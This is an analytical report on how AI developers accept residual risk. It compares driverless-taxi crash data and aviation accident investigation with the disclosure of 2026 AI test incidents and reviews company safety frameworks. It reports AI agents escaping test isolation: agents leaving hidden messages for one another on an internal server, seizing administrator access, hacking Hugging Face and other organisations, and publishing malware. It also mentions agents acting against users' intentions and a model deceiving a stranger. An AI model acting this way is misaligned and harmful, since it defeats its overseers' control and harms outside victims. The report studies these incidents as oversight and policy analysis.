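The evidence on driverless taxis is much better because crashes leave physical traces, US operators must report many of them to the federal road-safety regulator, and human drivers are an obvious comparison. The usual measure is crashes of a given severity per million miles.

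Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied. Waymo later extended the comparison on its website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

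In an earlier study by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, the difference between Waymo and human drivers depended on which crashes were counted. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 0.6 per million miles, against 2.8 for human drivers, a reduction of about 80%. For all crashes reported to the police, the rates were 2.1 and 4.7, a reduction of 55%.

Human crash rates need adjusting before they can be compared with Waymo's, because Waymo must report even minor contacts, while human drivers often don't report theirs. The US government estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police. Kusano and colleagues therefore raised the human rate for injury crashes to include unreported ones. If police records contain only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the correction raises the human rate by 47%. A fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes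 than the corrected baseline would have about 71% fewer than the uncorrected one. The advantage is large either way, but about nine percentage points of the 80% come from the correction.

The researchers also matched the type of vehicle, the type of road and the areas where Waymo operates, since city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways. They compared Waymo with the people who drive there, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a careful professional driver in a new car would want a stricter baseline. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), working with the reinsurer Swiss Re, came closer to one in a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

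Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion at these distances. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. This follows from the same 3/n rule, since three divided by 275 million is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate they used. At that rate, human drivers would have had only one or two deaths in Waymo's 127 million miles.

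A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses around 20 times. Waymo reported no injuries, so the crash rates could not have revealed the problem. A regulator in this industry can also overrule an operator's decision to accept a risk. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her.

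### Causes, unreported harms and harms spread thinly

Crash rates usually count every crash a car was in, whoever caused it, so a driverless taxi's rate includes crashes where another driver hit it from behind at a red light. This matters less when the human baseline counts crashes the same way. Insurance claims also help because they reflect legal responsibility more closely.

Cause is much harder to establish with chatbots. A person who writes about suicide to ChatGPT may have been suicidal for years. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, according to the US government's survey of drug use and mental health, so any service with a billion users will have many such people. OpenAI's 0.15% figure therefore can't show whether ChatGPT makes people more suicidal, less suicidal or neither. Researchers would need to follow similar people who do and don't use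 the chatbot, and even then the heaviest users might have differed from everyone else before they started.

Some harm also leaves no trace that outsiders can find. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If nobody else knows about such conversations, a coroner or public-health researcher has no reason to connect a death with a chatbot. The operator may hold the only record, and an automated detector may not have flagged it. Similarly, someone whose AI agent leaked their data may never learn how a fraudster got their details.

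Other harms are too small in each case for anybody to report. When Common Sense Media's testers asked ChatGPT to do 80 pieces of homework with its tutoring mode switched off, it completed all 80, though it usually suggested the tutoring mode first. Before the teenage version launched, it had completed about 80% of the homework requested. One finished worksheet does little harm, but if millions of pupils learn a little less algebra each year, the loss could be large. No incident report would record it, and schools would struggle to distinguish it from losses with other causes.

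### Whether the benefit justifies the harm

Operators often defend a product by saying it helps more people than it hurts. This is a serious argument in the case of driverless taxis. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over a certain distance and driverless cars would injure 20. Banning driverless cars would then mean 80 more people injured, and they matter as much as anyone a driverless car hits.

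Critics reply that the 20 may include people whom a human driver would never have hit, perhaps because the software makes mistakes that people don't. Such people would gain nothing from the injuries that others avoided, and the pedestrians among them never agreed to the exchange. Whether a benefit to one person can make up for harm to another is an ethical question that can't be answered with crash rates. But pedestrians who don't know whether they will be harmed or spared have some reason to prefer the safer fleet, because it lowers their own chance of injury.

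The argument is weaker for chatbots, because nobody has measured the benefit and the harm on the same scale. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users turn to it in a given week to study, look things up, practise skills or get work done, and compares keeping them away from AI to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. That figure measures use, not benefit, and may include teenagers who copy answers. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people, for example if a confident student gets help with an essay and a suicidal one gets a bad reply. OpenAI could fairly respond that some suicidal users have nobody else to talk to and that ChatGPT may have helped many of them, but its published figures don't show how many felt better or worse afterwards.

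A favourable balance can be a good reason to keep a product on sale, but it doesn't excuse a fault that the operator could fix while keeping the benefit. Waymo's low crash rate was no reason to let its cars go on passing school buses. Common Sense Media found that some mental-health apps made for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. It accepts that ChatGPT, as a much larger and more global product, may reasonably work somewhat differently. Still, if a small app can alert a parent that quickly, OpenAI would have to show why the burden of faster alerts would outweigh their benefit before anyone could call the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.

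## The disclosure record: what the public was told and when

Outsiders can judge how a tester handles residual risk only if they learn about the harm its precautions fail to prevent. In the 2026 test incidents with known dates, testers mostly told the public within about a week of discovering what had happened, but discovering it could take months. Most of the dates come from the organisations that ran the tests, and outsiders have had little chance to check them.

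### A timeline of the 2026 incidents

| Test incident | Happened | Detected | Victims told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: January break-in | January | August, by Anthropic | — | By 9 September |
| Anthropic: three incidents at Irregular | From April | 23–24 July, by Anthropic | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May | — | — | September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 19–20 July, by OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
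| OpenAI: four accounts on other services | July | By 28 July, by OpenAI | In progress on 28 July | 28 July |
| AISI: test with open internet | 25–28 July | 28 July, by AISI | — | 4 August |
| Meta: one company | — | — | — | August |
| OpenAI: website attacked in Irregular's test | — | — | — | August |

Dashes mark dates that remain unclear.

Anthropic published its first three incidents a week after it started looking for them, but about three months or more after the earliest one happened. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. A rule requiring publication within a week of discovery would have changed little in these cases, because most of the delay came before anyone looked. Monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped more.

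Even so, a few days can matter. Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had published malware on the real internet. AISI began its own test the next day, with Mythos 5 among the models and the internet connection open, and finished two days before Anthropic's announcement. Whether Anthropic warned AISI privately is unclear. A warning might have led AISI to close the connection, although AISI had left it open after OpenAI's public notice of 21 July about a larger break-in. That notice did prompt Anthropic to begin its search two days later and stop all its hacking tests the same day.

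The column on victims depends on who counts as a victim. Anthropic notified three organisations, but the malicious package in one of its incidents ran on 15 systems. Its July report describes contacting the security company that owned one of those systems and the team that runs the package library, but doesn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14.

In a case involving a German wiki, the AI company reportedly had the information weeks before outside researchers published their findings. If so, the public learned of it from the researchers rather than the company.

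### How OpenAI's account changed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified itself as the agent's owner five days later.

The two sides of California's lawsuit describe the discovery differently. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, programmer Simon Willison's summary of a talk OpenAI gave in August, suggests how both versions arose. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether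 OpenAI itself had been affected. On 19 July it found an attack on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two attacks were the same incident.

In its first notice, OpenAI also said that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described earlier failures of that isolation. Agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal software server on 12 May, and one reached the internet through it on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the server, and by 4 July they had overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests.

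OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. That would make the lapse a failure of internal reporting rather than an attempt to hide something from the public. The recorded delay depends heavily on which date counts as detection. OpenAI told the public within two days of the 19 July alert, but about eight weeks after the late-May sighting.

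OpenAI called its first findings preliminary and added to them on 28 July, at a security conference on 5 August, and in a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Publishing early and correcting later is a sensible policy, because waiting for a complete account would have delayed the warning that prompted Anthropic's search.

### More than 80 incidents, of which 27 were public

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, more than 50 incidents, or about two-thirds of the total, had not been disclosed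 to the public.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI developer has found. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, also quotes him as saying the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with the state. In the quoted statement, Pusateri neither disputes the two numbers nor explains the gap between them.

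The problem appears to extend beyond OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May METR documented 44 incidents across major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. This supports OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, but is irrelevant to whether it should have disclosed more.

No court has yet tested the allegation. If "lost control" is defined broadly, the total might include an agent that left a note for another agent on an internal server and harmed nobody. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, which could be true even if there were 80 other incidents. Only someone with the full list can tell whether the undisclosed incidents were trivial. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing a date, a severity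 rating and a one-line description for each incident.

California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September to get the details. By the state's account, it had not received the full list after nearly seven weeks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

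### The terms on which outsiders investigate

OpenAI invited two outside organizations, METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back when they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

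The researchers had seven questions to answer about events between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. The inquiry's terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI conducted its investigation. The late-May sighting and the 19 July alert fell outside the period. The inquiry therefore couldn't establish when OpenAI first had reason to act, and the public still has to rely on OpenAI for that information.

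OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. To protect its intellectual property, it also limited the researchers to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They wrote that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some also argued that the report should not be called independent, since OpenAI could edit it and would decide whether to invite the same people again. The researchers acknowledged part of this. They wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. This is a weakness even if every sentence in the report is accurate, because an investigator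 who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften the wording.

According to The Decoder, METR said investigators conducting a fuller inquiry should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or recreate the test environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the researchers had more than a thousand transcripts, and staff answered their questions. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model most responsible for the attack, so the researchers couldn't run it to see what else it might have done.

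In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a broader review with METR, which would receive all the transcripts and be able to query the relevant models. It planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the malicious-package incident but withheld the others for the time being to protect the victims.

OpenAI has since begun its pilot programme for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

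Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concluded that it gave less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

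Access to staff matters most for questions about who knew what and when. Transcripts can show what an agent did in May, but not why the people who saw it didn't alert those running the July tests.

### How much evidence should be public

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three researchers who investigated the attack, has argued in a personal capacity for much more openness about the risk that people lose control of AI (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). The science of that risk is young, and companies' claims about it are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could check the reasoning and reach their own conclusions.

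Cotra sees three benefits. Developers could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they can rarely do in private because they compete. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress than company staff do, could join the debate about standards. Readers could tell which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the company.

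The last benefit matters most for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If an assessor announces only that a company's precautions are adequate, the public can't tell whether the assessment was careful. Cotra concedes that investigators have limited time and must accept some redactions. The Hugging Face report described its methods but left out the prompts and code used in the analysis.

There are also good reasons to withhold some evidence:

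- **Security.** The agents in the Hugging Face attack used software flaws that nobody had known about. Publishing the details before the software's makers had fixed them would have helped criminals attack other users.
- **Misuse.** A full transcript of a successful break-in can serve as instructions for another one.
- **Victims' privacy.** Naming a company with weak passwords may attract more intruders.
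- **Trade secrets.** A model's raw reasoning may reveal to competitors how its developer trained it.
- **Candour.** A company that expects every admission to be used against it may stop looking for incidents or writing them down.

OpenAI's experience in California lends some support to the last reason. According to the state, OpenAI itself supplied the figure of more than 80, which then featured prominently in the lawsuit against it. Other developers may decide to tell investigators less, or to avoid counting. But California says it sued partly because OpenAI had refused to provide the details, so a company could also conclude that partial disclosure is riskier than full disclosure.

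Most of these reasons justify delaying or editing the details of an attack, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping its existence secret. Publishing the number of incidents, their dates and their severity reveals no software flaw or training method. The security argument also stops applying once the makers have fixed the flaw. Trade secrets need protection for longer, but a government investigator could read them in confidence.

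### Cruise and the missing part of the video

California had dealt with incomplete disclosure before, in the case of the driverless-taxi company Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video Cruise showed its officials the next day ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

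Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play it in meetings with regulators but had internet problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that the staff had intended to deceive. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation of the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

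California took 22 days to act on the Cruise crash and about four months to sue over the Hugging Face attack. Cruise needed a permit to put its cars on the road, so the regulator could suspend the permit without waiting for a court. OpenAI had no comparable permit, so the state had to ask a judge for an order. Evidence was also easier to find in Cruise's case because there was an injured woman, a crash scene and a video that another agency had seen, whereas the developer may hold nearly all the records of an AI test.

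The suspension gave other operators a strong reason to mention the worst part of a crash first. It may also have led them to consult lawyers before talking to a regulator. Any regulator that both collects information and punishes companies faces this problem, and aviation deals with it by partly separating the two jobs.

### Investigating air accidents

Under international rules, the country where an air accident happens must investigate it to prevent another accident, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators have access to the wreckage and the flight recorders. They should send a preliminary report to the other countries involved within 30 days and publish a final report within a year if possible.

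In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates aircraft accidents. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board leads the investigation, sets its scope and determines the probable cause. OpenAI chose its investigators, the dates they could examine and the questions they could answer, and it could redact their report, all powers that an aircraft manufacturer does not have over the board.

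Aviation also protects candour without leaving the company in control. US law bars the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board publishes transcripts of the relevant parts of cockpit voice recordings but doesn't release the audio. For less serious events, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots describe their own mistakes, NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. AI developers could report minor losses of control in a similar way, while an independent body investigated the serious ones.

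The comparison has limits. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas a company may never notice that an AI agent has broken into its systems. An investigator of AI incidents would therefore depend on developers to search their own records before an inquiry could begin. Aircraft types also stay in service for decades, so a finding that takes a year is still useful. OpenAI released a new flagship model within months of the Hugging Face attack, so a year-long inquiry might explain the behaviour of a model that nobody was using any more. The 30-day preliminary report may therefore be the more useful part of the system to copy.

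## Company documents: how developers decide a risk is acceptable

Frontier safety frameworks set out how developers intend to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They mostly deal with extreme harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic risk", such as a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the known break-ins of 2026 came near either level. A developer can therefore comply fully with its framework and still take the kinds of risk that have harmed outsiders so far.

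### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and published a separate document on its legal duties. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its framework in September 2025.

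| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A risk report every 3–6 months, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | A model that may have "High" or "Critical" ability in a tracked area | A model that approaches or reaches a "critical capability level" |
| Evidence | Tests of ability and behaviour, a review of safeguards, and a weighing of risk against benefit | A report on capabilities and a report on safeguards | Early-warning tests and a safety case |
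| Who recommends | Internal experts | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal staff |
| Who accepts the risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | A company governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board and a separate trust must approve in one special case | The board | Unclear |
| Which outsiders see the model first | Testers "as appropriate" | Testers, when OpenAI thinks the release warrants it | Testers, at Google's discretion |

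A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

All three companies keep the decision in-house. OpenAI is the most explicit about its chief executive's role, which includes accepting residual risk as a listed duty. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy, approve the risk report and then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

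The Decoder reported that OpenAI tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. OpenAI puts less well understood dangers in a research category and develops new tests for them. That is a sensible way to direct effort, but a serious danger can go without a threshold because nobody has yet learned to measure it.

### One release: Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November 2026. The hardest question in that release was whether AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic considers its threshold for this met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's overall rate of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one.

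Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a layered argument about the danger that a model secretly works against its developer. It argues that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The overall risk can then be low even though no single layer is certain. However, one mistaken assumption, for instance about how often models notice that they are being tested, can undermine several layers at once.

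METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, provided an outside check. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its report and extensive other data, and kept the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

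Four days later, Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a filing for its sale of shares that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

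Whether the company or one of its models has crossed this threshold affects who checks the next decision. Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. If the company has crossed it but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that the duty hasn't started. Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

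OpenAI used a more cautious test in August. After evaluating GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, for a few days, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A "cannot rule out" test puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters when there is little evidence.

### Why frameworks measure ability instead of risk

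A risk threshold requires an estimate of how often a harm will happen. Suppose a developer wants the yearly chance that its model enables a deadly chemical attack to stay below one in 10,000. Suppose 20 groups a year would try, and that without safeguards the model would give each a 1% chance of success. That comes to 0.2 successful attacks a year, so the safeguards must stop 99.95% of them. If only two groups tried, the safeguards would need to stop 99.5%, so they could fail ten times as often.

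The developer can estimate the 1% from trials with volunteers and harmless substitutes, and can attack its own filters to see how often they fail. But it has no good way to count the groups, and catastrophes of this kind are so rare that there is little history to use. Capability thresholds avoid the problem because they depend only on whether the model gives meaningful help. Anthropic's threshold for ordinary chemical and biological weapons, for example, is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them.

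Crossing such a threshold requires the developer to add safeguards but doesn't determine how much risk may remain. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies a severity but no probability. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase it said it had strengthened in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

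A capability threshold can also leave out the scale of use. A model that a billion people use creates a different risk from an equally capable one that only a hundred vetted partners use.

Ziosi and colleagues describe an established practice in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses any particular risk. AI developers often decide what they will accept after they know what the model can do and have spent the money to build it. Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's open problems into those where the science is unsettled, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where developers fail to do what everyone agrees on. Estimating the number of attackers is a problem of unsettled science. Where developers haven't written down in advance who may accept which risks, the problem is much closer to a failure of implementation,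 because companies in other industries already write this down.

Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and now asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It defends this standard by saying that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will reveal a dangerous model or which safeguards will be enough. The standard allows for new evidence, but someone has to judge whether the argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about this and thinks outside bodies would probably be the best judges, but it judges its own argument until such bodies exist.

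A rough risk threshold would still be useful, because others can correct a guess only if the developer states it. The developer in the example could publish its guess of 20 groups, and an intelligence agency or a rival could say that it was far too low.

### Marginal risk over five releases

The lack of a limit on total risk is more serious when developers judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. In an invented example, criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year before the first of five models appears, and each release raises that number by 15%. A developer that accepts any increase below 20% would accept all five releases, and attacks would roughly double to 201 a year.

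| Release | Attacks a year | Increase on previous release | Increase on the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 132 | 15% | 32% |
| 3 | 152 | 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 175 | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | 201 | 15% | 101% |

All five releases pass, and the number of attacks doubles even though no one decided that doubling was acceptable. If the developer had capped the total at 120, it would have had to stop at the second release or add better safeguards. The same thing happens if two companies take turns releasing models and each compares its model with the other's latest, and both can truthfully say that they added little.

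It is reasonable to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model denies its benefits to honest users and protects hardly anyone. But the baseline moves with every release, so risk can build up even when each release adds little. In one of its thresholds, for new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a fixed baseline, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It also promises to say when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Both measures protect against a slow build-up, provided that the company follows them when a release is at stake.

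### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind has likewise written that its use of the protections in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

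Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. The Future of Life Institute has criticised developers for weakening their commitments to pause.

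Anthropic's published reason is that the public's risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible.

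The argument is strongest when a rival has published the weights of a model that gives criminals the same help. Refusing the same request then protects few people, though it still stops anyone who wouldn't bother to switch models. The argument is much weaker when the rival's model is only about as capable, or when the rival might still fix its safeguards. Companies also see little of one another's precautions, so each may overestimate how careless the others are and use that to justify relaxing its own.

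Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. But a delay requires strong evidence to start, while the first promise lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race with secretive competitors, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

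### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks for the research group SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

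| Area | Median | Combined best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy one another's practices without any scientific advance. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

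No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance, the kind of failure AISI encountered when its agents acted against real people. Plans for keeping control of AI systems often described research still to be done. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, and that many kept phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing.

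The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so the percentages shouldn't be read as measures of safety. The researchers acknowledged that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Their criteria came from an earlier framework whose lead author also worked on this study, so a different team might have weighted governance or testing differently. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But the low scores on risk tolerance match what the documents contain and don't depend on small differences in weighting.

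### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September 2026. It had not let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test the model beforehand, although similar US organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) noted that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had again declined to give AISI access and that OpenAI might also withhold its new models.

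Anthropic gave no reason for the decision and didn't connect it with AISI's findings about Mythos 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The decision may have an innocent explanation. AISI had not yet resumed its riskiest hacking tests. The US government's temporary ban on foreign users of Mythos 5 in June may also have made Anthropic wary of sharing its successor abroad.

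Anthropic's policy calls for evaluations by outside parties "as appropriate" and doesn't name any organisation that must see a model before release. The policy therefore allowed Anthropic to leave out the body that had just caught the previous model deceiving a stranger.

AISI later tested Mythos 5.1 in its October simulations and found it far less likely than Mythos 5 to attack outsiders. The result was reassuring, but AISI published it more than seven weeks after the launch, too late to inform the decision to release, and Anthropic could not have known it in advance.

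### The November delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

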